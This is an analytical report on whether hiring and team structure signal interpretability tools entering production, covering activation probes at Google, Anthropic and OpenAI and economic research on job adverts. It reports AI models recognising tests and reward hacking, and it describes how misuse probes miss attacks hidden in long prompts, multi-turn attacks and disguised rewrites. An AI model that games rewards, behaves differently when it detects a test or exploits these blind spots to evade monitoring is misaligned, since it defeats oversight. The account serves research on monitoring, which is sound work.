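# Job adverts, hiring and team structure as early signs that interpretability is entering production AI systems

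## What are these signals supposed to predict?

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations, rather than only its inputs and outputs. The field exists because developers don't write a large language model's abilities by hand. They design a training process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability researchers try to work out those mechanisms, or at least to find internal signs of what a model is doing.

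For most of its history, interpretability was laboratory work, but some of it now runs inside commercial AI systems. People who forecast AI development want to know how much more will be adopted, and how soon. AI companies seldom announce such plans in advance, but they publish job adverts and describe their teams in blog posts, so an outsider might hope to infer the plans from these.

These signals are supposed to predict production use, which means using interpretability on a model served to customers, either to monitor live traffic or to change the model's behaviour. Audits before release count separately, even though they use the same tools. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model with a small detector for internal signs that the model had recognised a test as a test. The detector found such signs 8 to 17 per cent of the time, and Anthropic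 then artificially suppressed the concept of being tested to see what changed. Anthropic used interpretability here for an audit, so a forecast of production use should not count it.

### The tools, applied to one request

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers the case of a user asking Google's chatbot Gemini for help breaking into a company's network. Such malicious requests are hard to identify because they look much like a security engineer's legitimate questions, and somewhat like ordinary programming.

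Gemini first splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network then computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. One can picture each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property such as harmful intent. To build one, Kramár and colleagues took prompts with labels (attack or harmless), ran them through the model, saved the activations from a layer near the middle and fitted a classifier to them. The simplest version consists of one list of weights, *w*. For a prompt of *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the score is

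score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

Another function turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. If that number exceeds a threshold, the company can intervene instead of letting Gemini continue its answer.

Probes are attractive because they cost little. A company could have a second language model check every conversation, but if that model is as capable as the first, the bill may double. Gemini computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds only a tiny calculation. The best probes did about as well as Gemini models prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers also tried using the probe for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the doubtful 8 per cent. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars are wide.

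Probes have weaknesses too. Those that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts failed on long ones, because averaging over thousands of tokens can hide one malicious paragraph. One of their fixes uses the highest-scoring token instead. Attackers who adapt to the defence still succeed about as often as before. Probes also detect only correlations, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can find a concept in activations that have no causal effect on the output. This may be tolerable for a monitor if the correlation holds on real traffic.

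A probe finds only what its builders thought to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. Researchers train a small two-layer network to re-express activations using a very large dictionary of units, only a few of which may be active at once, and then to reconstruct the original activations. They hope each unit will match one concept a human can recognise, so that one might respond to malware and another to stolen passwords. The reconstruction loses a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million units into GPT-4 reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, written by Shah and Farquhar for Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, reports mostly negative results from applying sparse autoencoders to practical tasks, after which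 the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. A newer family of methods, which *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) calls verbalisation, uses an auxiliary model to translate activations into ordinary sentences.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a common method, which is to record the activations on two contrasting sets of text and subtract one from the other. The difference is a direction, and adding it to the activations pushes the model's behaviour that way. In the cyberattack case, engineers could add a direction associated with refusal whenever the probe's score is high. If adding a direction changes the model's answer, the direction has some causal influence, which a probe alone cannot show. Anthropic uses the term "response steering" differently,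 to mean adding written instructions to the prompt of its model Claude when a classifier flags possible misuse, which does not edit the activations directly.

Circuit-level intervention is the most ambitious of these methods. A circuit is a group of components inside the network that together carry out one task. To find the circuit for writing attack code, for example, researchers would treat the network as a graph, swap activations between a run on a harmful prompt and a run on a harmless one, and note which swaps change the answer. They would then form and test a hypothesis about each part that matters before they could edit or block the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues note that circuits found this way can approximate a model's average behaviour on a task while describing its behaviour on individual prompts badly. This is a serious handicap for a safeguard, which has to decide about individual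 prompts.

### What shapes behaviour at present

Companies get their chatbots to behave mostly by other means. Preference optimisation trains a model to produce outputs that people or other models rate more highly. In one version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that approximates the raters' preferences. They then train the language model to earn a higher reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from the fluent model it started as. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives it from the same objective. For the cyberattack request, raters would rank a refusal above a working exploit, and training would make refusals more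 likely without anyone needing to look at the model's activations.

In early 2025 Sharkey and colleagues described the techniques for controlling AI behaviour as mostly unrelated to interpretability. Preference data are still a standard part of training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists them, and Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* records human preference data in Google's later training stages.

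Not everything can be credited to preference optimisation, however. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal research note, traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. The note does not extend this claim to other companies' models. On reasoning tasks, automatic checking often replaces human judgement. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes human feedback as mainly for tasks that have no reliable checker.

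Interpretability therefore enters production as an addition to a training process that already shapes most of the model's behaviour. Kramár and colleagues justify their probes on the grounds that current methods of training a model to refuse do not hold up against determined attackers. Forecasting that interpretability will spread means forecasting more additions like this, which do not require anyone to abandon preference optimisation.

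### Who does the work

Research teams develop methods, test them and publish some of the results. Safeguards teams build and run a company's defences against misuse and harmful model behaviour. Product teams are responsible for the service that customers use, and care about its speed, its cost and how many legitimate users it turns away.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives the fullest description of a safeguards team. Its members come from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They write the usage rules, test models before release, run classifiers on live conversations and close accounts. They also work with the fine-tuning teams, for example on changes to the reward models. The classifiers Anthropic described in August 2025 were versions of Claude, so much safeguards work need not involve interpretability. Anthropic also has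 a smaller Safeguards Research Team, alongside the larger organisation that builds the deployment infrastructure. This team works on monitoring techniques and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules).

Shah, Farquhar and Dragan's *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) listed mechanistic interpretability as a subteam of the group concerned with long-term risk. A separate group, Gemini Safety, handled safety training for the current models. But by July 2026, Shah and Farquhar were writing that their team now put more weight on "landing things in production", and that its interpretability researchers had helped to implement Gemini's misuse defences.

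### Leading and lagging indicators

Economists have long sorted statistics by whether they move before, with or after the thing of interest. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* (2001) sets out the scheme for recessions and recoveries. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, move with the economy and so define the cycle. Leading indicators, such as housing permits and new orders, tend to change before the outcome they are used to predict. Lagging indicators, such as the average duration of unemployment, tend to change only after the outcome has occurred, but they help to confirm that an apparent turning point was real.

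For interpretability, the coincident event is the tool going live. The paper by Kramár and colleagues is a lagging indicator because it reports a deployment that had already happened. It is still unclear whether a job advert comes before or after the tool goes live.

The Conference Board applies six tests to a candidate indicator. It should track the business cycle, keep a consistent lead or lag, have a logical economic reason for its timing, rest on reliable data, avoid erratic jumps and appear promptly. No single series fully passes all six. Even good leading indicators give false alarms. Under one old rule of thumb, three consecutive monthly falls in the index of leading indicators signal a recession. Between 1959 and 1999, that rule gave false alarms in 1966, 1978, 1987 and 1995. Requiring a fourth month of decline removes two of those false alarms, but catches only three of the six recessions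 in the period. Anyone who sets a threshold for hiring signals will face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed events.

### From decision to deployment

Job adverts should appear before a tool goes live if the company has to hire someone to help build it. Suppose a company decides to put probes on its chatbot to detect cyberattack requests. It sets a budget, a manager gets approval for a vacancy, and the company posts an advert. After interviews, it hires an engineer, who learns the company's systems and then helps build the tool before it goes live.

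Outsiders usually cannot see the decision, the budget or the approval, so the job advert is the first step visible to them. It should precede deployment by the combined time needed to fill the post, train the new hire and finish the remaining engineering. That engineering may be substantial. Shah and Farquhar call production probes "quite a complex change" because they touch many parts of Google's infrastructure, and they credit the company's safety framework with getting work on defences started well before anyone needed them. A company might have to recruit for a long project that involves many systems.

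All this assumes that the company needs the new hire in order to deploy. Gemini's probes show how a company can deploy without hiring. The paper came from researchers already at Google DeepMind, its findings informed the deployment, and their interpretability colleagues helped to put it in place. In such a case, the company can go straight from decision to deployment, and somebody watching its careers page would have no warning. A company could also transfer engineers from another team or buy the tool from a supplier.

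The order can also reverse, with a release coming before the team and the advert. Anthropic introduced its Safeguards Research Team after releasing Constitutional Classifiers, a system of filters against jailbreaks, and invited applications in the same announcement. Those filters are not an interpretability tool in the sense used here, but they illustrate the sequence. Recruitment of this kind may still come before the team's next tool. An advert can also lead to no deployment at all, if the budget disappears or the probe fails its tests.

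This points to three possible signals. The first is an advert for interpretability work on a safeguards or product team, where the new hire would be close to live systems, whereas the same advert on a research team might lead only to papers. The second is a reorganisation that moves interpretability staff closer to safeguards or product teams, which could reveal a project that the company staffs internally and never advertises. The third is the tools and skills named in an advert. A request for experience with activation probes and with systems that serve models to customers suggests a job closer to production than a request for experience with sparse autoencoders and a publication record.

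## Where is interpretability already used in production?

To tell whether job adverts and reorganisations are early or late signs of deployment, we need to know when the deployments happened. By October 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed that they run probes on models they serve to customers. Steering is less clear, because Anthropic announced it as one possible safeguard and dropped the plan within days. No company is confirmed to have edited or blocked circuits in a model it serves.

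### Four levels of use

A claim that a company "uses interpretability" on its models could mean any of four things, two of which are research on a deployed model and an audit before release. In research on a deployed model, researchers study a model that customers also use, but the service stays the same. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found signs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 represents the rhyme "rabbit" before it starts writing the line that ends with that word. In an audit before release, the company applies an interpretability tool to a model it is about to launch and may fix the model as a result.

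The other two levels, monitoring live traffic and intervening on the served model, are production use. In monitoring, the tool runs on customers' conversations. In intervention, the company changes the model's internal computations while it answers customers, by steering or by editing circuits. A probe that causes other software to cut off an answer counts as monitoring here, because the probe doesn't change the model's computations. Someone who cares mainly about what customers experience might reasonably count it as intervention.

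### A tool for audits

Natural language autoencoders, a verbalisation method, can be valuable in an audit but unsuitable for live traffic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy learns to turn an activation *h* into a passage of text, and the other learns to turn that text back into an activation *ĥ*. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two activations, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². If the second copy can rebuild the activation from the text alone, the text must carry much of the activation's information. The trained versions recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

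This training does not guarantee that the text is true, and the explanations sometimes contain invented details. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other methods.

Anthropic used the tool before releasing Opus 4.6 (*System Card*, February 2026). An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's explanations suggested that the model was representing the user as a non-native speaker of English, which led researchers to faulty training data with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the explanations also showed signs that the model recognised a test on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, against less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The conversations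 were sampled from users who had agreed to share their data, so this comparison was research, not live monitoring.

For now, the method is limited to audits because it takes so much compute. It generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. The monitoring described below uses probes, which take far less compute.

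### Google's probes

In a January 2026 paper on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues describe probes that failed on long inputs. These probes had been trained on attack prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens, but Gemini accepts about a million. The researchers tested the effect of this difference by placing malicious requests inside very long prompts made up mostly of ordinary code.

A made-up example shows why averaging a probe's scores across all tokens fails on long prompts. Suppose a malicious passage of 100 tokens scores 10 per token, every other token scores −1, and an average above zero counts as an attack. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is (100 × 10 − 900)/1,000 = 0.1, so the probe catches the attack. In a prompt of a million tokens, the same passage leaves the average at about −0.999, so the probe misses it.

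An attention probe tries to solve this by learning which tokens deserve more weight. But it still computes a weighted average, and a huge number of small weights can swamp a few large ones. (The paper puts the fault down to false alarms on long prompts, but its results show no false alarms there for this probe, only missed attacks.)

MultiMax, the researchers' fix that relies on the highest-scoring tokens, has several sets of weights, *v*₁ to *v*ₕ, called heads. After a small network has transformed each token's activations into *y*ⱼ, the score is

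score = maxⱼ(*v*₁·*y*ⱼ) + … + maxⱼ(*v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ)

This probe caught nearly every long attack because ordinary text does not lower a maximum score. But any one of a million tokens can produce a stray high score, and a version with 20 heads raised false alarms on 82 per cent of ordinary long prompts.

The selected design computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten neighbouring tokens, then takes the highest one. This makes a single odd token matter less, while a malicious passage still stands out.

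| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe (highest window) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

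The overall error covers all the tests, including short prompts and multi-turn conversations. It weights a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which is a commercial judgement. Kramár and colleagues reason that real attacks are rare, so a probe that often bothered innocent users would be worse than one that missed some attackers.

Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. The team got similar accuracy from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions. It produced about 2,500 probe designs and closed roughly half the gap between the attention probe and the best performance the researchers thought possible. If systems like this do more of the design work, companies may need fewer specialists to deploy a probe, and job adverts would become a weaker sign that interpretability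 is entering production.

The researchers combined the probe with a prompted Gemini model by setting two thresholds on the probe's score and sending the model only the prompts that fell in between. One combination cost about a fiftieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. The probe worked better with Flash than with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at any budget.

The probe is not good enough to work alone. It missed 26 per cent of attacks that developed over several turns and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose. Flash missed 14 and 21 per cent respectively. These tests covered only what users typed, not what Gemini answered.

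The paper states that its findings "informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini". This is good evidence that Google was using probes for monitoring by January 2026. But "informed" doesn't specify which design Google runs, and the error rates above come from experiments, so they don't measure the live service's performance.

The paper's acknowledgements credit a Google workstream called Gemini Introspection with adding the probes to production. They name fifteen people who worked on it, none of whom is an author of the paper. An outsider tracking only the hiring of interpretability researchers would have missed many of the people involved.

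### Anthropic's classifiers and probes

Anthropic may have started earlier, though the evidence is ambiguous. In a recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the new head of the Safeguards team wrote that the team builds "constitutional classifiers and probes that run over every Opus conversational turn". Anthropic trains these classifiers to filter out jailbreaks, using synthetic examples generated from written rules about what Claude may discuss.

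The post is undated but must have been written between May and 10 September 2025. It mentions stricter protections that Anthropic had already switched on for Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025, and a copy of the post existed by 10 September.

It also doesn't specify the kind of probe. The word usually means activation probes, which Anthropic's alignment researchers published work on in 2025. Their best method added only one layer's worth of computation and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25 per cent. However, they recommended testing it against adaptive attackers before trusting that result. Anthropic's later paper describes its previous generation of defences as two separate language models, one checking prompts and the other answers, and presents probes as an improvement.

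Activation probes may have been running in mid-2025, but the post does not establish this. An advert posted in autumn 2025 could therefore count as either an early or a late sign of their use in production.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) provides firmer evidence. Attackers had learned to exploit the separation between the two checks by scattering a harmful request among harmless material, or by getting Claude to answer in terms that only made sense next to the question. Anthropic's researchers replaced the two checks with one classifier that reads the whole exchange, which roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses. But it needed 50 per cent more compute, so they looked for a low-compute check to put in front of it.

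They chose a linear probe, which computes a score at each token *t* from the activations of all Claude's layers:

*z*ₜ = *W*·*ψ*ₜ + *b*

Here *ψ*ₜ is the combined list of activations, and training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*. During training, the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens so a single odd token cannot trigger the alarm.

They also had to train the probe on labels that apply to a whole conversation. A harmful conversation can begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would teach the probe to mark that opening as suspicious. They therefore weight each token's training error in proportion to exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ), where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. This concentrates training on the tokens with the highest harm scores. It also heavily penalises high scores in harmless conversations, which is useful because one false alarm can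 cut off the rest of an answer.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so the combination does better than either alone.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for one open model with 27 billion parameters, compared with about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The complete system added 3.5 per cent as much computation as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers did.

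Testers then spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system, made some 198,000 attempts, and found one high-risk vulnerability. This is encouraging, but a single vulnerability is too few to estimate a precise failure rate. The claimed reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 per cent of harmless queries under the original system to 0.05 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison on production traffic gives 0.073 per cent for the previous generation, which would make the drop about a third.

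Anthropic was monitoring live traffic with an activation probe by December 2025, but the probe may not yet have blocked anyone. The researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of that traffic to the second classifier. They call this a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a new system scores real conversations but its verdicts don't affect them. Anthropic's announcement refers only to "deployment". The paper does say that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5", but that might describe the experimental set-up.

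The release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026 removed most of the ambiguity. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 February that Anthropic was deploying probes on Claude's internal activity to flag misuse. SC Media added that the probes monitor activations while the model generates a response, and Cyber Security News reported that there were six, all for cybersecurity. All three reports relay Anthropic's own announcement, so they count as one source. Anthropic said only that it might block malicious traffic in real time.

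### OpenAI and the spread of the method

OpenAI's earlier defences also worked in stages, but according to Cunningham and colleagues they began with a filter that identified the topic of a conversation. That changed with GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, states that Sol and Terra "are served with newly added activation classifiers" that can stop unsafe answers during generation. These classifiers are probes in the sense used here.

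The first public evidence is slightly older. A preview version of OpenAI's card contains the same statement, and the commentary *Frontier Model Safety Is Moving to Runtime* (2026) had discussed the classifiers by 27 June. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, explains that the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. OpenAI kept the same safeguards for its updated models, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

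OpenAI's disclosure is the clearest of the three. OpenAI wrote about models it was serving and a tool that could interrupt them, while Google wrote that research had informed a deployment, and Anthropic described a shadow test in its paper.

All three companies disclosed activation probes within about six months. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a probe from Anthropic's 2025 research as one of their baselines, so the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* was only partly right that the two companies had arrived independently at strikingly similar designs. Companies use each other's published methods, so a paper that appears after its own company has deployed a method could still be an early sign that competitors will deploy it. It is not known whether OpenAI drew on either paper.

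Vendors could spread the method further. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published *Models know when they’re reward hacking* on 17 September 2026. Reward hacking means earning a high score on a task without doing what the developers wanted, for example by copying a memorised solution. In tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download, Goodfire's researchers found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the test. They trained probes to detect it and argue that these make real-time monitoring possible. The study belongs at the research level because this argument doesn't show that any customer uses the probes that way.

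### Steering in a served model

The closest example to an intervention came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, Anthropic used the system card of 9 June to announce a safeguard against customers using the model for "frontier LLM development". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes some of the uses it targets, such as building the systems that train large models or designing the chips they run on.

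For cybersecurity and biology, Fable 5 openly passed restricted requests to a weaker model. In this case, it would keep answering, but less well and without customers knowing. The card listed "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" as possible methods. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

Of the methods the card lists, only steering vectors would count as intervention through interpretability. Modifying a prompt changes the input, and fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training. The card introduces its list with "such as", so it does not establish that Anthropic ever steered a customer's conversation. It does show that the company thought it could use steering in a commercial service.

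Users objected strongly, mainly to the secrecy. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reported that Anthropic apologized for having "made the wrong tradeoff". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that the reversal came within 48 hours. In the revised card, Anthropic describes a safeguard that falls back to an Opus model instead.

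Engineering is probably no longer the only obstacle to steering customers' conversations, since a company was willing to list steering among its methods. But a hidden change to a model's answers is harder to defend in public than a monitor that visibly stops them, which may slow the move from monitoring to intervention even if steering works well. Circuit-level intervention looks further off, since no company has made a similar announcement about it.

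### The dated record

The dates below show when each use became public, not when it began. Anthropic's shadow deployment started at least a month before the paper on it appeared, and the gap between deployment and disclosure is unknown for Google's probes. A job advert that appeared before a disclosure may therefore have come after the deployment. Meta, xAI and the customers of interpretability vendors are not in the table, but this is not evidence that they don't use these tools.

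| Company | Method | Level | First public evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Probes" on every Opus turn, type not stated | Monitoring, but not confirmed as interpretability | Between May and 10 September 2025 | *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* |
| Google | Probes for cyberattack requests in Gemini | Monitoring | January 2026 | Kramár and colleagues |
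| Anthropic | Linear probe with a second classifier, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Monitoring, in a shadow deployment | January 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Six cybersecurity probes, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Monitoring | February 2026 | SC Media; Cyber Security News |
| Anthropic | Natural language autoencoders, on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release | Audit | May 2026 | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
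| Anthropic | Steering vectors, listed as a possible method for Claude Fable 5 | Intervention, never confirmed and soon withdrawn | 9 June 2026 | Forethought; Interconnects |
| OpenAI | Activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | Monitoring, with the power to stop an answer | June 2026 | *Frontier Model Safety Is Moving to Runtime*; OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Probes for reward hacking in open-weight models | Research | September 2026 | Goodfire |

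## Do job adverts in general come before a company adopts a technology?

Economists have good evidence that companies which advertise for new kinds of work tend to do better in later years, but much weaker evidence that the adverts come before the company adopts the technology. Most studies treat the advert as the record of adoption because they have no separate record of when the company started using the technology.

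Suppose a company advertises for machine learning engineers in 2015 and its sales jump in 2018. The lag between the advert and the jump is three years whether the company started using machine learning in 2016, once the engineers had arrived, or started in 2014 and advertised because its first project went well. To find out whether the advert came first, a researcher needs an independent date for the adoption.

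### New job titles in old newspapers

The longest record comes from newspapers. In *Firm Technology Upgrading Through Emerging Work*, Atalay and Sarada (2020) used 9.26 million adverts that the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Boston Globe printed from 1940 to 2000. They kept only job titles that appeared in at least 20 adverts, which left 5.2 million adverts.

Each job title is dated from the years in which it appeared, with each year weighted by the title's share of that year's adverts. A title arrives in the year by which 1 per cent of its weighted appearances have occurred, reaches its midpoint at 50 per cent and disappears at 99 per cent. Comptometer operators, who worked a kind of mechanical calculator, arrived in 1941, reached their midpoint in 1952 and disappeared in 1974. For figure clerks, who did similar office work, the dates are 1950, 1970 and 1988. So a company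 that advertised for figure clerks in 1955 was asking for newer work than one that advertised for comptometer operators.

Newer job titles seem to go with newer technology. Among adverts from 1970 onwards, those with titles a decade newer mentioned information technologies about 0.9 more times per 1,000 words. The average was 1.6.

Atalay and Sarada averaged the dates across each company's adverts for a year, and compared companies within the same year. They could match 82,000 adverts to companies listed on the stock market. When a company's titles were newer by one standard deviation (about 3.7 years), its sales grew about 4 per cent more over the next five years and 6 per cent more over the next ten. Among companies that reported research spending, those with titles newer by the same amount also spent about 11 per cent more on research relative to sales. The link with sales growth remained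 after accounting for patents and research spending, so the adverts contained some information that the usual measures of innovation lacked. Privately held companies with newer titles were also somewhat more likely to go public within ten years.

This is probably the best case in economics for watching job adverts. The Philadelphia Fed, which published the paper, describes job openings in its summary as a window into a company's intent, and intent ought to come before action. Atalay and Sarada did not test that, because they propose job titles as a measure of technology adoption and so have no separate adoption date to compare with the adverts. The sales growth came after the adverts, and the research spending was from the same year, but neither can establish whether a company advertises before it adopts a technology, or how long before.

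The method is also hard to use on current adverts, because the results on sales depend on the midpoint of each job title's history, which nobody can calculate until most of that history is over. In 1955, for example, nobody could have known that the midpoint for figure clerks would be 1970.

### Adverts and later patents

*Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) comes closer to testing whether job adverts precede adoption. A general purpose technology, such as electricity, spreads to many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Economists usually recognise these technologies decades late, and Goldfarb and colleagues wanted to spot them sooner.

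The study used 202 million online job adverts posted in the United States between January 2010 and October 2019. It covered the 21 technologies from the consultancy Gartner's lists of hyped technologies that also appeared as skills in the job data, including blockchain, robotics and machine learning. It ranked them by how evenly their adverts were spread across industries, the number and share of those adverts that were for research jobs, and how evenly the research jobs were spread. In 2019 machine learning and related skills, such as data science, ranked at or near the top.

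The researchers checked the method against patents. Adverts helped to predict how many patents a technology would receive five years later, even after the researchers allowed for the patents it was already receiving. Adverts also helped to predict how many classes of patent the technology would reach, but less strongly, and that result disappeared with a six-year gap.

Patents are dated independently of adverts, so this is evidence that adverts come before patents. However, the researchers counted patents by grant date, which is about three years after the company applies. A lead of five years over the grant is therefore only about two years over the application. The comparison also covers only 20 technologies over a few years, although the full dataset has 202 million adverts.

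Patents record inventions, and Goldfarb and colleagues stress that they are a poor record of adoption, which is one of their reasons for using adverts. They also acknowledge that an advert is not a hire, that it does not directly show use of a technology, and that some companies may list a skill mainly to signal that they intend to use it. Their results support the claim that adverts precede patents, but do not show whether adverts precede adoption.

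If the researchers had run the study in 2010, machine learning would not have stood out, because too few adverts mentioned it. The commercial promise of deep learning became apparent only two years later. Interpretability may be at a similar stage now, in which case a forecaster could infer very little from a shortage of adverts.

### Adverts matched to company records

Several European researchers have linked adverts to what happened inside individual companies. Jensen and Schneider (2026), in *Digital skill adoption and employment dynamics*, used about 450,000 adverts from more than 7,500 private companies in Denmark between 2008 and 2019, and matched them to government registers of firms and employees. They trained language models to find the digital skills that each advert asked for. Leaving out the controls, their model for a company's employment *E* in year *t* is

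*E*ₜ = *δ*₋₄*D*ₜ₊₄ + … + *δ*₀*D*ₜ + … + *δ*₄*D*ₜ₋₄

Here *D* is the share of the company's adverts that ask for digital skills, and the *δ*s measure how employment moves with that share in earlier, current and later years. The terms for later years were close to zero, so there was no sign that companies had already been growing unusually fast before they started asking for digital skills. When the digital share rose by 10 percentage points, employment was 0.2 per cent higher in the same year and 0.6 per cent higher in the next, and then stayed at about that level.

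Unlike the newspaper study, Jensen and Schneider had a survey of what companies spent on information technology. The companies that spent the largest share of their sales on it were nearly 60 per cent more likely to ask for digital skills than those that spent the smallest, and more than twice as likely to ask for data science and AI skills. The survey covered companies only in certain years, so the researchers could not follow spending from one year to the next to see whether it changed before or after the adverts did. They confirmed that adverts and spending were correlated, then used the adverts as their measure of adoption.

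Companies plan digital projects in advance and may start to adjust their workforce before their job adverts change. Some upgrades, such as software licences for existing staff, may never produce an advert.

The Finnish evidence shows a longer lag and is much less consistent. Bäck, Hajikhani and colleagues (2022), in *Return of the Solow-paradox in AI?*, searched 407,000 adverts from 2013 to 2019 for AI skills and matched them to the accounts of 721 companies. After allowing for lasting differences between companies, they found that revenue per employee was about €43,000 higher three years after a company advertised an AI job, but they found no such link after one or two years.

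Bäck and colleagues treat an AI advert as the moment of adoption, so their three years are the wait between adopting AI and benefiting from it, and shouldn't be taken as the typical lead of an AI advert. The pattern also appeared only among companies with at least 500 employees, and it varied from year to year. For these companies, the estimate ranged from €78,000 less revenue per employee for jobs advertised in 2013 to about €39,000 more for jobs advertised in 2016. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that AI was too immature to help the first adopters. But the Conference Board asks for a consistent lead in a leading indicator, and here even the sign of the estimate changed between years.

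Newer work has not solved the problem of dating adoption. *Digital Technologies, Hiring, Training, and Firm Outcomes* (Marydas, Mathew and colleagues, 2025) matched about 1.6 million adverts to 5,237 Indian companies and reported that nearly 13 per cent were adopting AI in 2019, which it defined as having posted an advert containing an AI keyword. A company that trained its existing staff to use AI without posting such an advert would count as not having adopted it. The study cannot measure the lead time between advert and adoption because it treats them as the same event.

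Scheuffele and Brecht, in *Future-Relevant Technologies for Switzerland*, make the most explicit argument that adverts come early. Following Goldfarb and colleagues, they reason that a company needs people to develop an invention before it can patent it, so the advert should precede the patent. Yet they accept that companies may recruit only once a technology has proved its worth. They think adverts are valuable in both cases, because both show a company putting money behind a technology. That seems fair for ranking technologies by importance, but it doesn't help predict when companies will adopt them, because an advert may appear only after the technology has succeeded. Their data, some 1.08 million Swiss adverts from the last four months of 2024, cover too short a period to separate early adverts from late ones.

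### From thousands of companies to three

Even if someone established that job adverts come before adoption by an average of, say, a year, that figure would be a poor guide to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, because a reliable average over many companies can still be of little use for predicting what any one of them will do.

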